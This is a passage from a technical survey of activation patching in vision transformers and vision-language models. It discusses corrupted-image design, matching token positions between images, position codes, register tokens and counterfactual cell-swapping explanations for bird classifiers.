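Greyscale works better for questions about colour than for questions about what an object is. It keeps every outline, so a classifier will often still recognise a dog, and the experiment then fails the first condition. A greyscale photograph of a brown cow removes the brown but keeps the cow's shape, and many training sets include black-and-white photographs. But the grass and sky lose their colours too, so the model may respond to the whole picture being black and white. Repainting only the cow would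 isolate its colour better.

### Removing an object

Removing an object is simple in an artificial image. For the counting network that Huang and Chang trained, a grid with fewer shapes was still a normal input. In one test, the clean image contained a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted image contained only the rectangle, which reduced the count from three to one.

They then copied the rectangle's token from the clean run into the corrupted run. The patch raised the answer from one to two at layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), but never restored the full count of three. Since the rectangle looked the same in both images, its token evidently carried information about the missing squares by those layers.

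Removing an object from a photograph leaves a hole. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of removing people from 21,634 photographs. They blacked out the people for a ResNet and deleted the corresponding tokens for a transformer, then checked whether the networks still detected the other objects. The ResNet's predictions changed more than the transformer's. Part of the change could be because the network uses the person as context, since a tennis racket is easier to recognise in someone's hand, but the black area may also have interfered.

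Inpainting makes the hole look more natural by filling it with grass or replacing the dog with another animal. Another animal is better in one respect because it provides a specific wrong answer, such as "cat", while a classifier could choose almost any label for an empty lawn.

### Pairs of photographs

The most natural-looking corrupted image is another photograph. Pandey, one of the researchers behind the BLIP experiment, had already proposed using one in his undergraduate thesis, *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023). He planned to patch between paired images from the Winoground dataset, such as a mug in grass and grass in a mug. Both images show the same objects, so the comparison would focus on their relation. He had not yet run the experiment when he wrote the thesis.

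Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, developed the idea into a full method, NOTICE. They use the term "semantic image pair" for two images that differ in one labelled property, and built pairs from three existing datasets:

- SVO-Probes contains photographs labelled with a subject, a verb and an object. One pair shows a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass.
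- MIT-States contains objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings.
- The facial expressions dataset contains small greyscale photographs of faces, labelled with seven emotions.

Each clean image came with a question that had two possible answers, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The experiments tested two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which combine image and text differently. BLIP uses cross-attention, while LLaVA places image and text tokens in one sequence and processes them with the same self-attention.

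BLIP gave the exact expected answer to 66.1% of the facial expression questions, 44.6% of the MIT-States questions and only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the strict scoring, which required matching capital letters and verb forms, probably explains some of the failures. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched only questions that BLIP had answered correctly, so the clean run always contains the behaviour, but the SVO-Probes results describe only the small share of questions that BLIP got right.

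They then repeated the BLIP experiment with three types of corrupted image. With Gaussian noise, only the last MLP layers had a large effect, which fits the result of Palit and colleagues. With pairs of photographs, the middle layers were important. For the third type, they edited the original photographs with Stable Diffusion, for example by moving a seated man from sand to a chair. The middle layers were again important, and the maps closely resembled those from the photograph pairs.

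Golovanevsky and colleagues next looked for attention heads with large effects across all three datasets. They called a head "universal" if its effect was consistently at least two standard deviations above the average. In BLIP they found three, and assigned each a function after examining where it attended:

| BLIP head | Effect appears when | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Either the image or the text changes | Links a word to the matching part of the image |
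| Layer 5, head 3 | The image changes | Usually attends away from the named object |
| Layer 0, head 11 | The text changes | Reduces attention to a few uninformative squares that otherwise receive very high weights |

The first head linked "puppy" to the puppy and an emotion to the person's mouth. The second behaved differently on faces, where it resembled the third. In LLaVA, the paper reported seven universal heads that mattered for both image and text changes, all of which appeared to reduce attention to the uninformative squares. None linked words to objects as the BLIP head did.

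The patching results show that these heads influence the answer, but not that they perform the functions they are named for, which were inferred from attention maps. A head that attends to a puppy may be copying information about its colour or position, so the map alone can't show that the head detects objects. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that attention gives a plausible explanation of a prediction but not necessarily a faithful one.

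The choice of text position also had a large effect. In LLaVA, patching at the word for the correct answer changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average and revealed no universal heads. Patching at the marker that opens the model's answer changed it by up to about 0.4 and identified the heads listed above. Someone who tested only the correct-answer word might have concluded that no attention head in LLaVA mattered much.

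### How strong is the case for image pairs?

NOTICE's photographs share a label but show different scenes. The puppy and goat both lie on grass, but the grass, camera angle, lighting and size of the animal can all differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that these differences don't matter much because vision transformers can recognise objects against different backgrounds.

A network that recognises a puppy on any lawn may still represent the lawn in its activations but use only the puppy for its answer. In that case the background would have little effect on the final score, and the argument would hold. But the background could matter if the network uses the scene as a clue, or if a patched token combines poorly with the rest of the second image.

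A control experiment could measure the effect of backgrounds by patching between two photographs of puppies on different lawns and recording the logit difference between "puppy" and "goat". If backgrounds don't matter, the logit difference should hardly change. The agreement with the Stable Diffusion edits is indirect support, since an edited image can keep much of the original scene. However, some edits added extra fingers to a hand, and others changed more than the intended property. Simple descriptions such as "grass" gave better results than words such as "meadow".

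NOTICE also avoids having to match positions between photographs, because it pastes activations only at text tokens and the question is the same in both runs. The word "puppy" is at the same position in each run even if the animals appear on opposite sides of their pictures. The experiment can therefore show where visual information affects the processing of the question, but not which image tokens represent the puppy or where the image encoder recognises it.

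The comparison with noise is the weakest part of the case for image pairs. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer image pairs partly because the resulting maps resemble those from word swaps, and because earlier studies found that middle layers matter in transformers. But changing an image and changing a question could affect different parts of a model. If BLIP used the image only in its final layers, a map that highlighted the middle layers would be wrong, even if it closely matched the text results.

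NOTICE's layer maps also make the comparison less direct because they show the rise in the correct answer's probability without dividing it by the total drop. Noise and a second photograph may lower that probability by different amounts, leaving different amounts to recover. The recovery score would adjust for this.

Zhang and Nanda's findings are a better reason to distrust noise, because they observed an attention-head mechanism that noise disrupted and a name swap preserved. But they added noise to GPT-2's embeddings, whereas Palit and colleagues multiplied BLIP's embeddings. A similar test on BLIP would be more convincing, as would training a small vision-language model with a known mechanism and checking which corruption finds it.

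Some questions allow cleaner pairs than NOTICE's. To test left and right, Salazar and colleagues flipped the photograph horizontally. This changes the answer but keeps the same objects, colours and lighting, and most mirrored photographs still look natural. They also kept only pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. With vision-language models, it is also possible to change the prompt and keep the image fixed, as *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does.

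### Editing one part of a photograph

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) criticise NOTICE's pairs and generated images for accidentally changing the background or the main object. They try to satisfy the second condition by editing only the region that a question is about. The V-SEAM method can change objects, attributes such as colour, and relations between objects.

The process begins with a question about a photograph, such as whether an object is red. GPT-4o changes one part of the question, for example from red to green. SAM, a segmentation tool, outlines the object, and PowerPaint, an editing tool, changes that region. Wang and colleagues inspected the images and rejected about 10% because the edit had failed or had spread outside the intended area.

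They then kept only examples that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards, judging both answers against the original photograph. This guarantees the first condition, but it also excludes edits that left the answer unchanged, including cases where the model ignored the edited property or relied on something else. The results may therefore not apply to every question of the same type.

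Realism is harder to check. An edited car may look normal to a person but contain traces that the model can detect. One possible control is to repaint the red car in the same red and patch between the two copies. The answer should stay the same, so any large effect would come from the editing.

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, on 12,647 yes-or-no questions. Patching image and question tokens suggested that the models process visual information in layers 0 to 5, connect it with the text in layers 6 to 15, and rely mainly on the question tokens after that. Information about objects reached the text earlier than information about attributes or relations. The results broadly agree with NOTICE on the importance of the middle layers, although the two studies used different corrupted images.

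The lists of attention heads agree less well. None of the heads that Wang and colleagues list for LLaVA appears in NOTICE's list. The lists don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different questions and different tests. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in the same layer, rather than patching it from another image, and measured how the answer changed. The heads that helped the model answer correctly varied between objects, attributes and relations, but the heads that made errors more likely were often the same.

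Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, and InstructBLIP's from 87.0% to 91.7%. Removing ten random heads made little difference. The heads were identified and tested on the same collection of questions. On POPE, a separate benchmark about which objects are present in an image, LLaVA's accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

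These gains support the choice of heads, but they don't show that V-SEAM's edits are better corrupted images, because Wang and colleagues found the heads by running the models on the original photographs. The better argument for local editing is that it keeps the rest of the picture in place. When PowerPaint turns a red car green, the same image tokens cover the car in both runs, so a researcher can patch them directly, which is rarely possible with two separate photographs.

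## Matching positions between two images

Two photographs rarely show matching content at the same token position. Suppose a token covers a dog's ear in the first photograph and a hedge in the second, and patching its activation from the first into the second gives a recovery score of zero. Either the network doesn't use the ear or it can't use an ear in the middle of a hedge, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

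### Sentences line up because people write them that way

In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) studied how vision-language models judge whether an action is safe. In one of their pairs, the picture shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the question changes from "Can I stand behind the railing?" to "Can I stand beyond the railing?" They patched single tokens only in pairs where both versions had the same number of tokens and differed at exactly one position, so each token in one version had an obvious counterpart in the other.

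Positions in the two sentences used for patching match only because someone wrote the second sentence to fit the first. Two sentences taken from a newspaper would line up no better than two photographs.

A token's position in a photograph shows where something appeared in the frame, which depends on where the photographer stood. To patch between two photographs, a researcher needs a spatial correspondence, a rule that matches each position in one image to the position with the same role in the other. For a puppy and a goat on grass, the rule could match left eye to left eye. But the puppy has nothing that corresponds to the goat's horns, and there is no single correct way to match parts of one lawn to parts of the other.

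### A dog that moves 40 pixels

Positions can fail to line up even when two photographs show the same dog in the same pose. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares has 14 squares in each row, numbered here from 0 to 13. Suppose the dog's eye is in square 4 in the first photograph, which covers pixels 64 to 79 from the left edge, and the dog is 40 pixels, or 2.5 squares, further right in the second. The part of the dog that filled square 4 now covers pixels 104 to 119, which are the right half of square 6 and the left half of square 7.

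So no shift by a whole number of tokens aligns the two dogs. Pasting token 4 into square 6 puts the eye 8 pixels too far left, and pasting it into square 7 puts the eye 8 pixels too far right. If the dog also moves 8 pixels down, the contents of one square are spread over four squares.

The size of the mismatch depends on the model, so images that line up for one model may not line up for another. InternVL3, a vision-language model, can take a 448 × 448 image and pass 256 image tokens to its language model. Each token then covers 28 × 28 pixels, and the same movement is about 1.4 tokens.

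Cropping can correct a simple shift. Cutting 8 pixels off the left of the second photograph reduces the shift from 40 pixels to 32, which is exactly two squares. Changes of scale are harder to correct, because a dog that fills 4 × 4 squares from across the garden may fill 6 × 6 from nearby, so 16 tokens have to match 36. Resizing the picture fixes this for the dog but not for a background at a different distance.

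Cropping and resizing cannot correct for a change of pose. If a dog is standing in one image and lying down in the other, its head is in a different position relative to its legs. If its face is visible only in the first image, the tokens covering the face have no matching tokens in the second.

### Position codes

A vision transformer also gives each token information about its position. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common ways of doing this. InternVL3's image encoder adds a learned vector for each grid position before the first layer. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses a rotary code, which rotates each token's query and key vectors in every layer by angles proportional to the token's row and column, so attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Qwen3-VL uses both methods.

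Suppose a researcher crops the second photograph and pastes the dog's tokens two squares to the right. If the network uses learned position codes, each pasted token still carries the code for its old column, so the later layers receive conflicting information about where the dog is. If it uses rotary codes, the later layers rotate each pasted token according to its new column, but the token's contents come from attention computed at the old column.

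Tokens can retain information about their position through to a vision transformer's output. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to predict each token's position from the output of DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. The probe predicted the exact position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens.

Cui and colleagues tested how much the position code matters by mirroring it without moving any pixels, so that a token in the leftmost column received the code for the rightmost. They then asked the models left-or-right questions about photographs. In their main model from each of three series, 84.3% to 93.2% of the answers matched the answer for a flipped photograph.

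These results are only partial evidence that the models read direction from the code. The questions have only two possible answers, so an edit that merely disrupts the model can produce the opposite answer. Shifting the code by half the grid also changed most answers. When the researchers shuffled the codes at random, shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it, so the effect comes partly from direction and partly from disruption.

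The position code in each token is a problem for patching. Pasting a token into a different column can change the answer to a spatial question even if it transfers nothing about the object. The code probably matters less for a question such as "cat or dog?". Before the first layer, a researcher could subtract the old position vector and add the new one, but after several nonlinear layers the code is no longer a separate term and can't simply be subtracted.

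### Averages over many images

A patching map describes one pair of inputs, so researchers usually average over many pairs. In language, they can average over tokens that play the same role in each sentence. Meng and colleagues averaged results for 1,000 facts at the last token of the subject's name, wherever it fell in the sentence.

Averaging by grid position doesn't have that meaning for photographs. Suppose that in every image ten of the 196 tokens cover the dog's head, and that restoring any one of them gives a recovery score of 0.3, while restoring any other token gives zero. If the head is equally likely to be anywhere, the average map is flat, with 0.3 × 10 / 196 ≈ 0.015 at every position, even though the effect was concentrated in each image. If most photographers put the dog in the middle, the map peaks there because of how people take photographs.

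The alternative is to label the tokens in each image and average by label. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, grouped image tokens by whether they lay in the boxes around the two objects in the question, or in the rows or columns containing those objects. Labeling this way requires a box or outline for every image, and the average describes the whole object, not its parts.

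### What a token holds after several layers

Even when two images are perfectly aligned, a token's position describes its contents less accurately in later layers. A token starts as a description of its own square of the image, but each layer adds information from elsewhere, so patching "the token at the dog's ear" in a later layer also replaces information about other parts of the image.

Attention can do this in a single layer. Convolution needs more layers, but after seven layers of 3 × 3 filters at the same resolution, a cell depends on a block of 15 × 15 cells, which is wider than a whole 14 × 14 grid.

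Huang and Chang's counting experiment is a small example of the result. In it, the token of an unchanged rectangle carried information about two missing squares. Cui and colleagues also cite earlier patching work that found spatial information spread over all the image tokens of a vision-language model.

This makes it hard to choose which layer to patch. In early layers a token mostly represents its own square of the image, but a single restored token is surrounded by corrupted ones, and later layers may override it. In late layers restoring a single token can have a large effect, but the effect may not come from the part of the image that token covers.

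### Background tokens that describe the whole image

Darcet and colleagues found the clearest case of tokens that no longer describe their squares. In DINOv2, about 2% of tokens had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These are called high-norm tokens, because a vector's length is its norm. They stood out from around layer 15 of the 40-layer model, and most were on background squares that looked very similar to their neighbours.

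Probes suggested that the network had discarded what these squares showed and reused their tokens. Linear probes identified the position of a high-norm token only 22.8% of the time, about half the rate for ordinary tokens, and were worse at reconstructing its pixels. But the high-norm tokens were better for identifying the subject of the picture. A linear classifier given one randomly chosen token identified the type of aircraft in 79.1% of images when the token had a high norm and 17.1% when it was ordinary. The figures were 85.2% and 10.8% for makes of car, but 69.0% and 65.8% on ImageNet.

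A token over empty sky can therefore contain more information about the aircraft than a typical token does. Darcet and colleagues interpreted such tokens as places where the network stores and processes global information. When they trained new models with a few extra tokens that don't correspond to any image square, which they called registers, the high-norm image tokens disappeared.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, intervened on the high-norm tokens directly. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they found fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer that were consistently very active wherever a high-norm token was about to form, and called them register neurons. For each one, they copied its highest activation to a token of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both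 moved to the chosen token. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit to random neurons had little effect.

They also moved the high norms out of the image into an added blank token, called a "test-time register", and the model classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as before. When they set the register neurons to zero without moving the high norms elsewhere, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore needs high-norm tokens, but not at any particular position in the image.

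A further experiment tested what happens to the information in an image square when a high-norm token is moved onto it. CLIP can misclassify an object when the wrong word is written on it, and the writing caused this error in 50.5% of a set of about 1,000 such images. Moving high-norm tokens onto the writing reduced this to 7.5%, almost the same as painting over the writing (7.6%), so the network had evidently lost what those squares showed.

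For activation patching, this means that a square of sky in a photograph of a cat may hold a summary of the cat. Restoring its activation could bring back the answer "cat", and a patching map would then highlight the sky. The high-norm tokens also fall in different places in different photographs, so a patch at one position could replace a token that stores information in the target run with an ordinary one. The damage to the output would look like evidence that the background matters.

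With test-time registers, a researcher could move the high norms into an added token in both runs. That token would have the same role in every image, like the class token, so it could be patched without matching positions. Some newer models make this easier. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has learned registers (*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, 2026). But patching a register would not show where in the image its information came from. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises a related concern, that registers could separate a model's summary of the image from its local tokens and make the summary harder to trace to a location.

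A high norm isn't a reliable sign of useful content in every model. In the image generators studied in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the registers with the highest norms contained almost no information about the subject, and those with moderate norms contained more. The definition of "high" also matters. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, which selects some tokens even when all the norms are similar. A researcher should therefore look at the whole distribution before treating the selected tokens as registers.

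### Do the influential tokens lie on the object?

In *Where To Look?* (August 2026), Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh tested whether the image tokens with the largest effects cover the object that a phrase describes. They gave CLIP a photograph and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and measured the similarity between the image and text embeddings. They then added random noise to the photograph, restored one token at one layer from the clean run, and calculated the recovery score. Both runs used the same photograph, so each token covered the same square in both, and they did not need to match positions between images.

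For every token they also calculated intersection over union (IoU), a common measure of overlap. If $P$ is the token's square and $B$ is the box that a person drew around the object,

$$\text{IoU}(P, B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

This is the area that the square and the box share, divided by the area they cover together.

Over 100 samples, the correlation between recovery score and IoU was only 0.062. It was low at every layer, rising slightly in the later layers. Results were similar for larger vision-language models with two other corruptions, blur and a diffusion-based method, with correlations from −0.022 for LLaVA-NeXT with blur to 0.091 for Qwen-2.5 with the diffusion method. Some tokens did have large effects, and the highest recovery score in Qwen-2.5 with blur averaged 0.80. The researchers conclude that a token can be causally important without lying on the object in question.

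Their main example is a token with a recovery score of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049. The low IoU sounds as if the token barely touched the object, but it doesn't show that. When a square lies wholly inside the box, the shared area is the square and the combined area is the box, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of square}}{\text{area of box}}$$

With 16-pixel squares, a token in the centre of a 72 × 72 pixel box has an IoU of 256 / 5,184 ≈ 0.049 with the box. With the 32-pixel squares of some CLIP models, a box of about 145 × 145 pixels gives the same IoU. A person in a photograph can easily be that large, so the token may have been in the middle of the blue shirt.

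IoU can rank tokens in the wrong order. A square wholly inside a 112 × 112 box scores 0.020, while a square half outside a 32 × 32 box scores 0.111. The fraction of the square that lies inside the object would be a better measure, and an outline of the object would be better than a box, because a box also contains background.

This flaw affects the correlation less than it affects the example, because correlation doesn't depend on scale and all the squares wholly inside the box in one image have the same IoU. But combining images with boxes of different sizes adds variation unrelated to whether a token lies on the object.

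More seriously, the correlation could be low even if every important token were on the object. Suppose the box covers exactly 49 of the 196 squares, and only two tokens matter, both inside the box and with equal effects. The correlation is then only 0.18, because the other 47 tokens in the box have no effect. With one important token it is 0.12. So 0.062 should be compared with the value perfect localisation would give for the same recovery scores, not with 1. A simpler test would compare the share of the total effect inside the object with the share of the image it covers.

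Several of CLIP's highest-ranked tokens are better evidence because they didn't overlap the box, so they lie outside the object whatever its size. They might be high-norm tokens, since Jiang and colleagues found register neurons in CLIP too. *Where To Look?* doesn't test this, but it would be easy to compare the norms of the influential tokens with those of the rest.

Another possible explanation is the output measure. Noise damages the whole photograph, so restoring a clean piece of wall might raise the similarity to almost any sensible caption. Subtracting the similarity to "the lady with the red shirt" would remove much of this general improvement and leave the part that depends on the shirt.

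Attention mixing alone doesn't explain the layer results well. If it were the only cause, the correlation should be high in early layers, where tokens still represent their own squares, and then fall. In CLIP it was low from the start. But restoring one clean square among 195 noisy ones may have so little effect in early layers that the recovery scores there are mostly random variation.

### Ways to avoid or reduce the mismatch

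In an artificial image, a researcher can place every object exactly on the grid squares, as in the counting images that Huang and Chang used. The positions then match by design, but the result may not apply to photographs.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues tested whether alignment also makes a task easier for the network. They trained vision transformers to classify two objects in a picture as the same or different. In one condition, each 64 × 64 object fitted exactly into a block of squares, allowing 36 layouts for "same" pictures and 72 for "different" ones. In the other, objects could be anywhere, allowing about 100 million layouts.

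Training on aligned images did not improve accuracy. With 16-pixel squares, the transformer reached 100% accuracy on new objects in both conditions. On coloured shapes, a different kind of object, it scored 85.6% after aligned training and 91.0% after unaligned training. With 32-pixel squares the difference was larger, with scores of 82.4% and 96.9% respectively. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of layouts in the unaligned images helped. This early exploratory experiment measured accuracy, not internal mechanisms. Still, it may be better to train the network on unaligned images and use aligned ones only for patching.

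One way to match positions is to edit an image while keeping its layout. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also made 60 pairs of images in which both images had the same question, such as "Can I cross now?" with different traffic signals. They marked the edited region with a mask and patched every image token that overlapped it. Only 14 pairs were identical outside the mask, because the editing software had made small changes elsewhere in the other 46.

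The same study patched both text and images. In the language model's early layers, patching the one changed word gave a recovery score near 1, while patching the edited image region usually gave a lower score. This is possibly because the changed word had not yet mixed with other tokens, whereas the image tokens had already passed through the image encoder, which can spread information beyond the mask. The unintended edits could also have lowered the image scores. Comparing the 14 clean pairs with the other 46 would help separate the two explanations.

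Editing also limits the questions a researcher can ask, because the edit has to keep objects in the same position. Changing a traffic light's colour stays within its outline, but making a standing dog lie down moves its body to a different part of the image.

Positions can be matched by using a known transformation between the two images. Salazar and colleagues flipped photographs horizontally, which moved every object by a simple rule. In a grid with 14 columns numbered from 0, for example, column 3 moves to column 10. The contents of each square are mirrored too, so a matched token isn't an exact copy. Cui and colleagues mirrored only the position code, which avoids pasting image content. Both approaches mainly suit questions about left and right.

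Patching every token on the object avoids having to match individual parts, such as ears. Song and colleagues made this easier by swapping the positions of two objects, so that the boxes around them covered the same two areas in both runs. In ordinary photographs, the object may cover 16 tokens in one image and 36 in the other. A researcher could average the activations of the 16 tokens and patch the result into all 36 positions, but this would erase the arrangement of the object's parts.

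An object's box may also miss much of the relevant information. For left-or-right questions, Song and colleagues found that patching the boxes restored the answer less often than patching the full rows or columns containing the objects.

**Patching every position at once** avoids having to choose tokens. Song and colleagues nearly always restored the answer this way, and *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also intervenes on the full sequence, on the grounds that visual information is spread over hundreds of tokens. The result can identify a layer, but not a location in the image.

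Restoring the residual stream of every token in an image encoder, including the class token, does not show which layers matter, because the recovery score is 1 at any layer. Patching a single attention head or MLP at all positions is more informative. But with two different photographs, this still replaces the component's output at each position whether or not the content matches, so its response to an ear in one image may replace its response to the background in the other.

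One way to match positions is to search for the best match. Goyal and colleagues, for example, searched over rearrangements of one image's cells to find the exchange that changes a classifier's answer. Matching one token at a time between two 14 × 14 grids gives 196 × 196 = 38,416 possible pairs. If the researcher keeps the pair with the largest effect, some of that effect may come from chance or disruption, so the match needs a separate test, such as checking whether the same parts of the animal also match in other photographs.

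Choosing the pair of positions with the most similar activations avoids selecting for a large effect, but it selects for a small one instead. The closest match to a dog's ear is the part of the cat that the network already represents in nearly the same way, so patching changes the activations very little.

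## Transplanting image regions to explain a classification

Some researchers copy features from one image into another to explain a single decision, such as why a classifier labelled a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant. They want to know which parts of the picture the decision depends on, not which layer or attention head produced it. This work began before "activation patching" was a common term, and from the start researchers had to account for birds appearing in different positions and poses.

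### Swapping cells between two birds

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with two photographs that a convolutional network assigns to different classes. The query image $I$ shows the auklet, and the distractor image $I'$ shows the cormorant. They split the network into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an image into a feature map, and the second, $g$, turns the feature map into a probability for each class. They then build a mixed feature map:

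$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Each row of $f(I)$ holds the numbers for one cell. The gate $a$ has one entry per cell, which is 1 if the auklet's cell is replaced and 0 if it stays. The $\circ$ operation multiplies each row by its entry. The permutation $P$ reorders the cormorant's cells. Suppose $a$ is 1 only for cell 10, and $P$ moves the cormorant's cell 31 into row 10. The mixed map is then the auklet's map with cell 10 replaced by the cormorant's cell 31. If $P$ leaves the order unchanged, the formula describes activation patching at fixed positions.

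Goyal and colleagues look for the smallest number of swaps that changes the answer to "cormorant". Checking every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy search, which takes the best single swap each time:

1. Copy one cormorant cell over one auklet cell, run $g$, and record the probability of "cormorant".
2. Do this for every pair of cells. On the 7 × 7 feature map in their bird experiments, that is 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials.
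3. Keep the swap that gave the highest probability.
4. Search again from the changed feature map, without the swaps already made, until the network prefers "cormorant".

Letting cells move freely makes the search much larger. A 16 × 16 grid has 256 single swaps if each cell stays at its own position, but 256 × 256 = 65,536 if any cell can go anywhere. Testing every combination of two free swaps would take about 2.1 billion trials, compared with about 131,000 for two rounds of greedy search. But greedy search chooses one swap at a time, so it can miss two swaps that only work together.

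### The bird experiments

The main experiments used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 200 bird species. Changing the classification took an average of 7.4 swaps when the second species was chosen at random, and 5.3 when it was a similar species. Some of the chosen cells made sense to a bird watcher, such as those covering head plumage or yellow wing spots. In another case, the search replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs.

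A search that picks the most effective of 2,401 swaps may pick one that works by chance. Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the search with different photographs of the second species, and the first swap replaced the same cell of the query image 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the second species. The choice of cell therefore depends partly on which two species the network has to tell apart, although some cells seem to be influential whichever species is the alternative. The check did not cover which cell the search copies from the second image.

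The selected cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but randomly chosen cells might often do so too, because the birds fill much of many photographs. The paper gives no figure for random cells. At this depth, it is also hard to tell what a cell contains from its position. In VGG-16's last feature map, a cell can depend on a region 212 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so a swapped "beak" may include information about most of the cormorant.

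Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the swaps could teach people to tell species apart. In short sessions, 26 graduate students in machine learning practised on nine photographs of two species and then took a test on five more. The average test score was 78.8% when the lesson highlighted the best swap after a mistake in practice. It was 74.3% when the lesson instead used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight influential regions, and 71.1% when students were only told that they were wrong.

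The advantage over no explanation reached only an 87% confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only 51%, so the study doesn't show that people learn better from swaps than from an ordinary heatmap. Even a clear advantage would be indirect evidence about the network, since people can learn a real difference between species from a highlighted region even if the classifier doesn't use that difference.

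### Requiring the same body part

In the photographs that Goyal and colleagues used, the two swapped cells lay near the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the search to prefer a beak for a beak and a wing for a wing. They used a second network, trained without labels, to compare the cells. If $u_i$ is its vector for query cell $i$ and $u'_j$ its vector for distractor cell $j$, the match between them is

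$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i \cdot u'_k / \tau)}$$

The matches for one query cell add up to 1, and a smaller $\tau$ (they used 0.1) favours the closest matches more strongly. The search then maximises

$$\log p(\text{new class}) + 0.4 \log s_{ij}$$

For example, suppose that replacing the head with legs gives the new species a probability of 0.30 and a match of 0.001, while replacing it with the other head gives a probability of 0.20 and a match of 0.1. The totals are about −3.97 and −2.53, so the head scores higher even though the legs affect the classifier more.

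Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search take cells from several photographs of the second species, since a single photograph may hide the relevant part. To save time, they tested only the 10% of cell pairs that matched best. These are their results for VGG-16 on the same bird dataset, counting all the swaps needed to change the answer:

| Search | Same body part | Swaps needed | Time (seconds) |
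|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both, testing the best 10% of pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The original search does worse here than the 20% in the 2019 paper, probably because Vandenhende and colleagues chose the image pairs differently. They paired each query with a random photograph of the species that the network most often confused with it, while Goyal and colleagues could choose birds in similar poses.

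The matching constraint alone increased the number of swaps needed from 5.5 to 6.8, so the unconstrained search had needed fewer partly because it could swap unlike parts. Replacing a head with legs produces a feature map that no real bird would, and the classifier's response to it may tell us little about how it handles real photographs. But if we only want to know what changes this classifier's answer, the leg swap is a valid result, and the constraint excludes it because people find it hard to interpret.

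When Vandenhende and colleagues used features from a bird classifier to match the cells, the swaps joined the same body part only 10.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the network trained without labels. They explain that a bird classifier learns to separate different kinds of beak, whereas matching needs similar features for all beaks. A classifier's own activations may therefore be a poor way to align two images for activation patching. A detector trained on labelled body parts reached only 22.2%, so better matching would not have helped much with a single distractor image.

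Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger teaching study, with 25 paid participants and 155 pairs of species. With randomly chosen photographs, participants scored 80.5% after seeing the matched swaps and 76.7% after seeing the original method's swaps. In a second condition, the scores were 82.1% and 64.3%. The first comparison is the fairer estimate of the benefit, because the researchers selected photographs for the second on which their method matched body parts better.

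### A generated counterpart

Another approach is to generate a second image in which everything stays in place, so there is no need to search for matching positions. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) does this with a cycle-GAN, a pair of image generators that learn to translate between two classes of image without matched examples. The cycle-GAN turns an image of one class into the other while mostly keeping its orientation, lighting and background. The result is kept only if the classifier gives the new class a score of at least 0.8.

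To find which differences between the two images matter, they then rank the pixels with a heatmap method and copy the highest-ranked region from the real image into the same position in the generated one. The more the real class's score rises for a small region, the better the heatmap. The DAC score summarizes this as the area under the curve of the rise plotted against region size.

These swaps happen in pixels, so they aren't activation patching. But one of the heatmaps, a modified Grad-CAM, comes very close to it. For the real image $x_R$, the generated image $x_C$ and a layer's feature map $C$, it calculates

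$$\left.\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial C}\right|_{C = C(x_C)} \cdot \big(C(x_C) - C(x_R)\big)$$

where $y_j$ is the score for the generated image's class. Apart from the sign, this is the attribution patching formula that Nanda later proposed for language models, applied to a convolutional network. Eckstein and colleagues took the absolute value, which discards whether a region supports the class or counts against it.

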